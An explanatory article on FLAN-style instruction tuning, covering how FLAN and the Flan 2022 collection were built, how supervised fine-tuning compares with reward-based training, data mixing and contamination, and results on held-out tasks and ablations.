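# FLAN-style instruction tuning: following and combining unseen commands, and where it falls short of reward-based training

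## What is instruction tuning, and why was it invented?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out written commands. Developers take a model that has only learned to predict text and train it further on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language and paired with a correct answer. In the best-known early example, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a Google model with 137 billion parameters, the numbers (or weights) that training adjusts. They wanted the resulting model, FLAN (short for Finetuned Language Net), to perform kinds of tasks that were not in the tuning data, given only a description of the task.

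### What a base model does with a question

Instruction tuning starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large amount of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats.

This procedure doesn't mark any part of the input as a request. If the input is a question, the model outputs whatever tends to follow such a question in documents. That may be an answer, but it may also be another question, because quiz questions in the training text usually come one after another, as the post-training handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out.

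*Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025) reproduces two such failures from early GPT models. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The input "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are sensible continuations, the first as the next item in a list of exercises and the second as the rest of a sentence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes such behaviour to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. It adds that making a model larger does not by itself make it better at following instructions.

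### Prompting and single-task fine-tuning

Before instruction tuning, there were two main ways to get useful work out of a base model. One was to leave its weights unchanged and write the input so that the most likely continuation was the desired answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested this systematically on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only a task description. In few-shot prompting, it also receives some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests, followed by the new case.

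Few-shot prompting often worked well, but zero-shot prompting worked less well. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because a bare instruction can leave even a person unsure what form the answer should take. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify what the table should include. Prompts also had to look like text from the training data. Bosma and Wei (2021) describe in *Introducing FLAN* how a user might classify a film review by writing a sentence that quotes the review and stops just before the word "positive" or "negative". This is an odd way to ask, and on some tasks no wording helped much. For instance, GPT-3 did poorly at natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

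The other way was ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. It gave strong benchmark results, but Brown and colleagues point out that each task needs its own dataset, usually of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They also note that the tuned model may pick up accidental regularities in that dataset and do badly on anything outside it. Bosma and Wei add that the developer must store a separate set of weights for every task.

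Instruction tuning combines features of fine-tuning and prompting. Like fine-tuning, it changes the model's weights using labelled examples, but the examples cover many tasks. As in prompting, the user selects the task by writing text. The table shows how a user would get the model to translate "The dog runs." into "Le chien court." with each method.

| Method | Training added to the base model | What the user types |
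|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | None | Translate English to French: sea otter => loutre de mer, peppermint => menthe poivrée, The dog runs. => |
| Single-task fine-tuning | Thousands of English sentences with their French translations | The dog runs. |
| Instruction tuning | Many tasks, each phrased as a command with its answer | Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." |

Wei and colleagues measured English-to-French translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with human reference translations from 0 to 100. Their base model scored 11.2 with no examples in the prompt and 31.5 with five. FLAN scored 32.9 with no examples, although the version they tested had seen no translation datasets during tuning. The base model could evidently translate already, and tuning on other tasks let it do so from a plain command.

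However, the base model's zero-shot score may understate what it could do, because its prompts came from the GPT-3 paper, which had optimised them for a different model. FLAN also scored only 16.7 when translating into Romanian without examples, while the base model scored 22.9 with five, so a command did not always replace demonstrations.

### Two training objectives

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The main alternative is reward-based training, in which the model generates its own answers and training pushes it towards those that score higher. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, set out both objectives. With x for a prompt, y for an answer, p(y | x) for the probability the model gives that answer and R(x, y) for its score, they come to this:

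**SFT:** maximise Σ log p(y | x), summed over the given pairs of prompt and answer.

**Reward-based training:** maximise Σ E[R(x, y)], summed over the prompts, where E is the average over answers y that the model itself samples.

The SFT score depends only on the probability the model assigns to the given answer. Because probabilities add up to one, raising that probability lowers the total for all other answers, but the score does not depend on how that total is divided among them. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the given answer is "Canberra". One model puts probability 0.6 on "Canberra" and 0.4 on "I do not know", while a second puts 0.6 on "Canberra" and 0.4 on "Sydney". Both get the same SFT score, log 0.6, or about −0.51, so SFT cannot penalise the false answer more heavily than the admission of ignorance. It also does not reward a correct answer in other words,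 such as "It is Canberra", unless that wording is also in the data.

A reward can capture these distinctions, but only if its scoring rule treats the cases differently. If a correct answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, the first model's expected score is 0.6 and the second model's is 0.2. Under the common rule of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, both models score 0.6, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them, just as SFT didn't.

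In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as whether a final number is right or a program passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the coding model Mellum 2 was trained with mechanical checks because all the prompts allowed one and a learned judge would have added noise.

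Reward-based training is limited too, because it can act only on answers the model produces. If every sampled answer to a prompt scores zero, the scores don't show which direction would be better. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open account of a training recipe from Amazon, therefore drops prompts the model already solves and, in most stages, those it never solves. SFT avoids this problem because a person or another model can supply an answer that the model in training would never have found.

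Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed how much this can matter by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations and others for the unknown starting value. They used SFT to teach one group of models to work forwards through the steps, another to work backwards, and a third to use either method at random. All three groups reached about 80% accuracy on short puzzles. They then received reward-based training on longer puzzles. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while the models that had seen both methods rose to 95% or more because they learned to match the method to the puzzle. Rewards did not lead the single-method models to discover the other method. The task was synthetic and the model small, but the result shows why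 anyone comparing the two objectives needs to know which examples the models saw first.

### Origins

Instruction tuning was developed within about a year. In April 2021, *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi et al., 2021) released Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks with the guidelines that researchers had originally written for paid annotators. The team fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest. Including the instructions improved results on the unseen tasks by 19%, and the gain grew with the number of training tasks. Without instructions, training on more tasks didn't improve results.

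FLAN followed later that year, using a model roughly a thousand times larger. Bosma and Wei say it was not the first model trained on instructions but was, to their knowledge, the first to apply the technique at scale. Its instructions were also much shorter, with task definitions averaging 8 words, compared with 134 in Natural Instructions, according to a comparison that O'Connor reproduces. At about the same time, Victor Sanh and colleagues built T0 by applying a similar method to an 11-billion-parameter model.

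OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022. OpenAI first trained it on people's demonstrations of good answers, many of them to requests from its customers, and then used RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the procedure as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. FLAN's tuning also took less than 2% as many training steps as its base model's original training.

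### Its place in current training

In 2025 and 2026, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions is usually an early stage of post-training, the training that follows the base model, and reward-based training comes after it. The Rufus-Air recipe, for example, begins with SFT on 9 million examples, goes through six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and finishes with RLHF. Chang and colleagues argue that the SFT stage builds capability as well as preparing the model for later stages. After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against 84.2% for the finished model released by the base model's developer. It scored lower than that model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with 68.2% against 73.9%. Reward-based training then improved other results substantially. The stage aimed at instruction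 following raised the score on IFBench, which tests precise constraints on an answer, from 63.8% to 77.8%.

The examples in such a stage have changed greatly since FLAN. Much of the Rufus-Air data consists of long worked reasoning and records of models using software tools, and other models wrote a large part of the data. Only the objective and the practice of mixing many tasks remain from 2021.

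The order of stages is not fixed either. In *Olmo 3*, a fully documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) added direct preference optimisation (DPO) between SFT and training with verifiable rewards. DPO adjusts the model directly from comparisons between answers and needs no separate reward model (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The team also trained a variant, RL-Zero, that goes from the base model straight to reward-based training. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reverses the usual order. Its developers trained five specialist versions with rewards, merged them into one model and only then applied SFT, to repair weaknesses such as unfamiliarity with formats for agent work. The SFT took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for the reinforcement learning.

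However, a model that skips SFT may still have been trained on instructions, because many developers now put instruction data into mid-training, a late phase of building the base model that still uses next-token prediction. The Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon teams both do so deliberately. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN's own data among the mid-training sources. Recent base models have therefore been trained on many commands followed by answers, so an experiment that applies rewards "directly to the base model" does not show what rewards achieve without such examples.

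InstructGPT differed from FLAN in its prompts and example answers as well as in its use of rewards, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. The same difficulty affects most claims about instruction tuning, and it complicates four questions. Does a tuned model perform kinds of task absent from its tuning data, and does it do so by acting on what the instruction means? If it can summarise and translate, will it translate its own summary when a user asks for both at once? Do models trained on rewards cope better with requests unlike anything in their fine-tuning data? Finally, SFT raises the probability of a given answer whether or not the model had any basis for it. Does this teach the model to make things up, and do rewards correct it?

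## How is a FLAN-style model built?

Wei and colleagues made nearly all of FLAN's training examples from 62 public labelled datasets, because creating a similarly broad collection from scratch would have taken a great deal of work. They turned the datasets' entries into instructions with answers, choosing how to word the instructions and how much of each dataset to include in the mixture.

They sorted the datasets into 12 task clusters, which are groups of datasets of the same kind. Eleven clusters have a clear theme:

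- natural language inference
- reading comprehension
- commonsense reasoning
- reading comprehension that also needs common sense
- questions answered from memory
- sentiment analysis
- paraphrase detection
- working out what a pronoun refers to
- turning structured data into sentences
- translation
- summarisation

The twelfth cluster holds miscellaneous tasks, such as mathematics questions and judgements of grammar. The clusters differ in size, with eleven datasets for summarisation and only two for reading comprehension with common sense. The researchers used the clusters mainly for testing, leaving a whole cluster out of training before measuring performance on it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

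### From dataset entry to instruction

A template is a sentence pattern with gaps to fill from a dataset entry. The team wrote ten by hand for each dataset, and a program picked one at random for each training example. Datasets in the same cluster needed their own templates because their contents differ slightly. For instance, one sentiment dataset contains film reviews and another Yelp reviews.

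Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task, which gives the model a second task from the same data. With a sentiment dataset, the model normally reads a review and predicts its label, but with a reversed template it reads the label and writes a review.

The table applies three templates to a shortened and reworded entry from CommitmentBank, a natural language inference dataset. A speaker has been talking about an exercise bike, and the task is to judge whether a statement about her follows. The first two templates are FLAN's, and the third is invented to show a reversed template.

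| Instruction given to the model | Target text |
|---|---|
| Riding the bike is a chore, and I don't enjoy it much. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "she likes riding the bike"? OPTIONS: yes / no / it's impossible to say | no |
| Premise: Riding the bike is a chore, and I don't enjoy it much. Hypothesis: She likes riding the bike. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? OPTIONS: yes / no / it's impossible to say | no |
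| Write a statement that this passage contradicts: Riding the bike is a chore, and I don't enjoy it much. | She likes riding the bike. |

Earlier models received the same kind of entry in other forms. For T5, an older Google model, the input began with "cb", an abbreviation of the dataset's name, followed by the two labelled sentences. That works only if the model has trained on the dataset, because otherwise the tag means nothing. GPT-3's prompt ended with "true, false, or neither? answer:" to make the label a likely continuation. FLAN's wording is close to what one would write to a person, but it is a poor prompt for an untuned model. FLAN's base model scored near zero on most text-generation tasks when given such instructions.

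Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset so that the model would not become tied to one wording, but in their tests, adding datasets helped much more than adding templates. They trained models with one, four or ten templates per dataset, and with either one dataset or up to four in each of seven clusters. Using more datasets raised the average score on three held-out clusters by almost 10%. Using more templates had a very small effect with one dataset per cluster and none with up to four. The team suggests this is because a model of this size doesn't easily overfit to a single task.

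### Listing the permitted answers

In a classification task the correct answer is one of a few labels, but a language model can output any text. Researchers had usually dealt with this by ranking the labels by the probability the model assigns to each, then taking the top label as the model's answer.

Ranking can go wrong because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model assigns 0.30 to "no", 0.25 to "yes", 0.15 to "definitely" and 0.10 to "that's right". The three ways of agreeing total 0.50, but comparing only "yes" with "no" returns "no".

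FLAN's classification prompts therefore end with OPTIONS and a list of the labels, as in the first two rows of the table. The target is one of the listed labels, so tuning shifts probability from other wordings to the listed ones. The list also specifies which distinctions the task requires. In the bike example, it shows that "it's impossible to say" is an acceptable answer, which isn't clear from the question alone.

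### Mixing the datasets

The datasets vary widely in size. CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, has 250 training examples, of which the team used 200 for training and 50 for development. The largest part of ANLI, another inference dataset, has 100,459. If the team had pooled all the examples, the model would have trained mostly on a few large datasets.

Two limits prevent this. The team kept at most 30,000 training examples from any dataset. It then sampled datasets in proportion to their size, but counted no dataset as larger than 3,000. If n is the number of examples kept from a dataset, the dataset's share of the samples is:

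**share = min(n, 3,000) ÷ the sum of min(n, 3,000) over all datasets**

Suppose a mixture has three datasets with 30,000, 1,000 and 250 examples, and each dataset is weighted by its size up to a cap of 3,000. The weights are then 3,000, 1,000 and 250, so the datasets supply about 71%, 24% and 6% of the samples. Without the cap, the shares would be 96%, 3.2% and 0.8%.

A drawback of the cap is that small datasets repeat sooner. In this mixture, each example from the two smaller datasets appears ten times as often as one from the largest.

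The rule also balances datasets but not kinds of task. The eleven summarisation datasets can have a combined weight of 33,000, while the three paraphrase datasets can reach only 9,000. A cluster's influence on FLAN therefore depends partly on how many datasets of that kind researchers had published.

### The training run

The base model was LaMDA-PT, which Google had trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. About 90% of that text was English. Instruction tuning took 30,000 steps, each updating the weights using a batch of 8,192 tokens, for a total of about 246 million tokens. That is roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion tokens used in the original training. The team says tuning took at most 2% as many steps as the original training. The percentage is much lower for tokens, presumably because each step of the original training processed a much larger batch.

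A training run took about 60 hours on 128 of Google's TPUv3 cores. The team repeated it for each cluster it wanted to test, leaving out different data each time, so "FLAN" refers to a set of models trained with the same recipe.

Most examples are short, so processing them one at a time would waste computing capacity. The team therefore used packing, which joins several examples into one sequence, with a special marker separating each input from its target. An input could have up to 1,024 tokens and a target up to 256. The team included summarisation in training but did not test FLAN on it, because the average input in most summarisation datasets is longer than 1,024 tokens.

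### The Flan 2022 collection

In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google used a much larger collection to tune two model families, T5 and PaLM, producing Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) released the data and tested which parts of the training method mattered. The collection combines FLAN's original datasets with P3, the pool of prompts used to train T0, and with Super-Natural Instructions, the successor to Natural Instructions. It also adds new dialogue, programming and reasoning data.

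The collection has 1,836 tasks, while the same team counts 62 in the original FLAN. Comparing these counts overstates the change, because 1,556 of the tasks come from Super-Natural Instructions and each source defines a task differently. The team gave Super-Natural Instructions only about 25% of the sampling weight, with 28% for P3 and 46% for the original FLAN data combined with the new dialogue and programming tasks.

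Longpre and colleagues set these weights using their own judgement and the results of an experiment in which they removed one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture. A model trained on the full mixture scored 47.3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Removing the P3 tasks that were not already in FLAN lowered the score to 44.7, and removing the original FLAN data lowered it to 45.7. Removing Super-Natural Instructions, which had by far the most tasks, lowered it only to 46.8.

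The collection also changed the form of the examples:

- **Mixed prompts.** Some training inputs contain only an instruction, while others also include two, three or five worked examples.
- **Reasoning steps.** Some targets explain how to reach the answer as well as giving it, a format known as chain of thought.
- **More reversed inputs.** The older collections already contained some reversed tasks. The team added them for the dialogue, programming and reasoning data, at a rate of three reversed examples for every ten ordinary ones. A programming task, for instance, can supply the code and ask for the problem it solves.
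- **More varied layout.** The instruction may come before or after the worked examples, the separators change, and a multiple-choice question may appear with or without its list of options.

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by training versions of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, each without one component. The table gives their scores. "Familiar tasks" are eight datasets represented in the training collection, and "reasoning" is the average over five datasets with prompts that ask for step-by-step answers.

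| Training data | Familiar tasks, zero-shot | Reasoning, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without reasoning steps | 73.3 | 28.8 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Without added reversed inputs | 73.8 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Without balanced weights | 71.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 38.7 |
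| Original FLAN data only | 68.4 | 24.6 | 41.4 | 34.8 |

Reversed inputs made no difference on familiar tasks but added almost nine points on zero-shot MMLU, more than any other component. They add no new facts or documents, so they seem to help by widening the range of tasks.

The result for few-shot prompts is more mixed. In *The Flan Collection*, a post on Google's research blog, Longpre and Roberts (2023) say that mixing prompt types improves performance with every type. Removing few-shot prompts lowered zero-shot MMLU by three points, and in a separate experiment, adding as little as 5% few-shot prompts markedly improved zero-shot results. But without few-shot prompts, the zero-shot score rose from 35.8 to 38.9 on reasoning and from 26.2 to 27.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. The abstract of the ICML paper, also titled *The Flan Collection*, more cautiously claims "equivalent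 or stronger" performance, which fits the first two results better than the last two.

The team also varied the number of tasks from 8 to the whole collection. Scores on familiar tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. MMLU scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled, except in the smallest model, which peaked before reaching the full collection. Longpre and colleagues warn against assuming that even more tasks would help regardless of their quality and diversity.

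A comparison with OPT-IML, a similar project at Meta, suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on things other than its list of training tasks. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022. Yet the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU, slightly above the 49.1 of OPT-IML's 175-billion-parameter model. Longpre and colleagues suspect that varied layouts and mixed prompts account for much of the difference. However, they did not test layout separately, and the two projects started from different base models, which could explain the gap just as well. The earlier finding that extra templates barely helped FLAN also casts doubt on their explanation, although those templates varied the wording more than the layout.

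### Instructions written by people and by models

The data described so far comes mainly from research datasets, whose creators wanted tasks that a program could score. The answers are often a label, a name or a sentence. People also ask chatbots for advice, plans, letters and explanations, which need different examples.

Some training examples come from people who write instructions and answers specifically for training. Others come from real conversations with chatbots, in which users write the requests and an existing model writes the answers. A model can also write both the instructions and the answers.

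*Self-Instruct* (2022), an early example of the third method, used 175 human-written seed tasks, 25 of them classification tasks, as examples from which GPT-3 generated more. This produced about 82,000 examples by Longpre and colleagues' count. Because the seed tasks steer what the model writes, *Self-Instruct* aimed for varied and interesting uses. It also measured how closely the seeds resembled its test instructions, using ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. The average similarity between a seed and its closest test instruction was 0.21 for Super-Natural Instructions and 0.34 for a set of 252 instructions modelled on users' needs. In 2023, Stanford researchers adapted the method for Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

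Model-written data is cheap to produce and can target any skill, but a model asked for many examples tends to repeat itself. To reduce repetition in Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, the Allen Institute for AI gave the writing model a different persona each time. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes taking about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asking GPT-4o for a problem that suited each one.

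Tülu 3 combines all these sources in its 939,344 SFT prompts. The Flan 2022 collection supplies 89,982 of these, or about 9.6%. Two sets written by people, one by paid experts and one by volunteers, supply under 2%. Real users' conversations with GPT-4 supply 10.6%, and the persona-based prompts about 30%. Most of the rest comes from other public datasets for mathematics, coding, safety and languages other than English.

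The team tested some of these sources by removing them one at a time. Without the persona data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The persona data included prompts built around the same types of constraint as IFEval, which helps explain the large drop. Without the users' conversations, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares chat answers with those of another model, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The team did not run the same test for the Flan data, so its contribution to Tülu 3 is unknown.

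### What current recipes keep

FLAN's data is still used, though usually as a small part of a larger dataset. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-budget open model, includes it in an SFT mixture based on Tülu 3, alongside real conversations and human-written examples. FLAN items also appear in data for direct preference optimisation. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) lists 14,486 of them in the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset.

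The largest quantities of Flan data go into mid-training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues included 5 billion tokens of it in a 100-billion-token mid-training mixture. They chose the data after it improved question answering in short trial runs.

FLAN's examples are benchmark entries inside templates, so a model trained on them may already have been trained on the questions in a later test. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets in their mid-training sources, and Flan was one of the most affected. They removed the matches, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. Scores on DROP then fell substantially, perhaps partly because the team had removed useful training questions as well as test questions. If the trial runs used uncleaned data, some of Flan's apparent benefit for question answering may also have come from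 leaked questions.

Most current SFT data looks quite different from FLAN's. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a mixture of about 5.27 million examples, 51% of them mathematics and code answers from other models. According to Chang and colleagues, the Rufus-Air recipe uses 9 million samples containing 44.5 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as FLAN's whole tuning run. Its samples average about 4,900 tokens, nearly four times the length of the longest example FLAN could use.

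The methods for handling the data have changed less. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, still packs examples together, but in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Developers also still limit how much of the mixture any one kind of example can fill. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a small model for phones and other devices, sorts examples into 1,511 narrow categories within six broad families and uses them to assign quotas. This controls the balance between kinds of task directly, which FLAN's cap on each dataset did not.

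## How well do tuned models perform tasks they were never trained on?

How well a tuned model performs on new tasks depends on what counts as new. Some earlier work counted a task as new if its dataset was absent from training, so researchers could train a model on one set of film reviews and test it on another. Wei and colleagues were stricter with FLAN, counting a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data included nothing from any of its clusters, which are groups of similar tasks. To test natural language inference, they tuned the model on translation, sentiment analysis and other tasks but on no inference data. Bosma and Wei explain that training on one question-answering dataset might help with another, which would skew the results.

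Because each tested cluster needed its own model, no single version of FLAN achieved all the published results on unseen tasks.

### How strict is the hold-out rule?

Task clusters overlap, so leaving one out can still leave similar tasks in the training data. The team removed the clearest overlaps. When testing inference, it also dropped paraphrase detection from training, and vice versa, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is similar to judging whether one follows from the other. When testing reading comprehension that needs common sense, it dropped both ordinary reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

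Other overlaps between training and test tasks remained. ARC and OpenBookQA are both sets of multiple-choice science questions, but the team filed ARC under questions answered from memory and OpenBookQA under reading comprehension. The rule therefore allowed training on OpenBookQA when the team tested ARC. FLAN's classification prompts also all list the permitted answers. A model can learn to pick from such a list in one cluster and do the same in another, so part of the gain on unseen tasks may come from this shared format.

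In the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) call the categories of language tasks "fuzzy". They kept four kinds of task out of training: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, sentence completion, and deciding which sense of a word is meant. Holding out all four at once let them test one model on all of them. They included sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to inference.

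Pretraining is a harder problem, because the base model may have already seen the test questions. Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining text for runs of words, usually about 13 long, that also appeared in test examples. In four datasets, at least 97% of the examples had such an overlap, but most overlaps were in the background passages and did not reveal the answers. Among datasets with a reasonable number of examples without overlaps, removing the overlapping examples lowered the score by more than 1% only on ReCoRD and PIQA.

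That search finds copies of test questions, but a base model can also learn a task from other examples of it. Webson and colleagues point to websites that list trivia questions with their answers, in effect training data for answering questions from memory. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for signs of this in 12 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, by checking whether each beat a baseline that always gives the most common label on 16 classification datasets. Models beat the baseline far more often on datasets published before their training data was collected. On tasks with no possibility of contamination, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

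Li and Flanigan found no link between a dataset's age and the accuracy of models fine-tuned on it, which suggests that newer datasets aren't simply harder. Their evidence is thinner for recent datasets, which account for only 56 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

These findings weaken any claim that FLAN performed tasks that were entirely new to it. They matter less for the comparison between FLAN and its base model, because both had the same pretraining. That comparison measures what tuning on *other* tasks adds to what the base model had already learned.

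### FLAN's scores

With no examples in its prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had none, and on 10 when GPT-3 had them. Both counts use the template that scored best on each dataset's development set, a group of labelled examples kept separate from the test set. Someone with a new task has no such examples for choosing the wording, which can greatly affect the score. On WNLI, a small inference dataset, FLAN averaged 61.0% across templates but scored 74.6% with the chosen one. Webson and colleagues therefore reported T0's median score over all prompts rather than selecting among them.

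GPT-3 also had different training data and more parameters than FLAN's base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The table compares FLAN with its base model. The last column gives results from other models fine-tuned on the task itself. All scores are percentages, and FLAN's are averaged over templates.

| Dataset and task | Random guessing | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Fine-tuned on this task |
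|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 50.0 | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| TriviaQA, questions from memory | – | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| ANLI round 1, inference | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 50.0 | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 90.4 |
| DPR, pronouns | 50.0 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 84.8 |
| StoryCloze, choosing an ending | 50.0 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 89.2 |

The gain varies widely in size and kind. On SST-2 and TriviaQA, the base model already did well when given examples, and tuning on other tasks made the examples unnecessary. On ANLI, FLAN beat the base model even when the latter had examples, so tuning added something that a few examples didn't. On DPR, FLAN remained closer to guessing than to a model trained for the task. It did worse still on SNLI, another inference dataset, scoring 43.0%, compared with 54.7% for the base model with examples and 91.3%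 for a fine-tuned model.

An instruction alone was often not enough when the answer had to take a particular form. In the WebNLG task, a model writes sentences that express a set of structured facts, and ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between its answer and a reference text. FLAN scored 50.6 without examples, well below the base model's 68.3 with three examples. With examples in the prompt, FLAN scored 68.5. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples clarify the output format.

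Instruction tuning also made the model easier to adapt through prompt tuning, in which developers leave the model's weights fixed and train a short sequence of vectors that precedes the input. Using 32 training examples from RTE, an inference dataset, Wei and colleagues reached 52.4% with the base model and 83.0% with a version of FLAN whose instruction tuning had included no inference data. With the full training set, the gap narrowed, and the scores were 82.0% and 91.7%.

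### Why sentence completion gained so little

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, many of them phrased as unfinished text. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. On Winogrande, where the model identifies what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 68.3% to 67.3%.

Wei and colleagues argue that instructions are largely redundant for tasks like HellaSwag, which match the base model's original objective. A program can rank the possible endings of a HellaSwag passage by the probability the model assigns to each. Adding "choose the best ending" provides almost no information and makes the input less like the ordinary text on which the model learned to judge continuations.

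Webson and colleagues partly tested this explanation with T0. When they removed the instructions from HellaSwag, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's. Removing them from Winogrande made little difference. StoryCloze doesn't fit the explanation well either, since it also asks for an ending but FLAN gained almost 13 points on it. Redundant instructions therefore explain some of the weak results, but whether a task involves completing text doesn't reliably predict whether tuning will help.

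Tuning could also make a model much worse at a task. On ReCoRD, which involves filling a gap in a statement about a news article, the base model scored 87.6% with one example, while FLAN averaged 67.8% with none.

### FLAN's three ablations

An ablation removes or varies one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, testing the models on unseen tasks. They varied the number of task clusters used in training, the instructions, and model size.

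The team also tested how the number of task clusters used in tuning affects performance. They held out inference, commonsense reasoning and questions answered from memory, then tuned models on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose as they added clusters, with no sign of levelling off at seven, except that sentiment analysis contributed very little. They added the clusters in a fixed order, starting with those that had the most datasets, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each cluster would contribute alone, or fully separate the benefit of more kinds of task from that of more datasets.

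FLAN's improvement might have come from training on many tasks rather than from the instructions. To test this, the team tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labelled with the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table shows average scores on unseen tasks.

| Prompts during tuning | Prompts during testing | Average over four clusters | Inference | Questions from memory |
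|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 | 56.2 | 56.6 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 37.3 | 50.5 | 25.5 |
| Task and dataset names | Instructions | 46.6 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| Task and dataset names | Task and dataset names | 47.0 | 60.2 | 40.8 |

In the last row, the test prompts had the same form as the tuning prompts, so a simple mismatch between the two can't explain why names worked less well overall than instructions. Names did better on inference, but largely because of a high score on CommitmentBank, whose test has only 56 examples. The result shows that instructions help during tuning, but not which features of an instruction the model uses. The next section covers that question.

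Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters and tested them on the same held-out clusters. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on these unseen tasks but made the other three worse. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

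### Smaller models can benefit too

The finding on size did not hold for other models. T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although the largest GPT-3 is about 16 times its size. Tuning also improved a 3-billion-parameter version of T0. On 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests contributed by researchers, at least one T0 model beat untuned Google models.

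Webson and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference from FLAN. T0 started from T5, which learned to fill in missing pieces of text before it learned to continue text, and they consider this more effective pretraining. T0's prompts were also more varied. For example, one prompt for paraphrase detection presents the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

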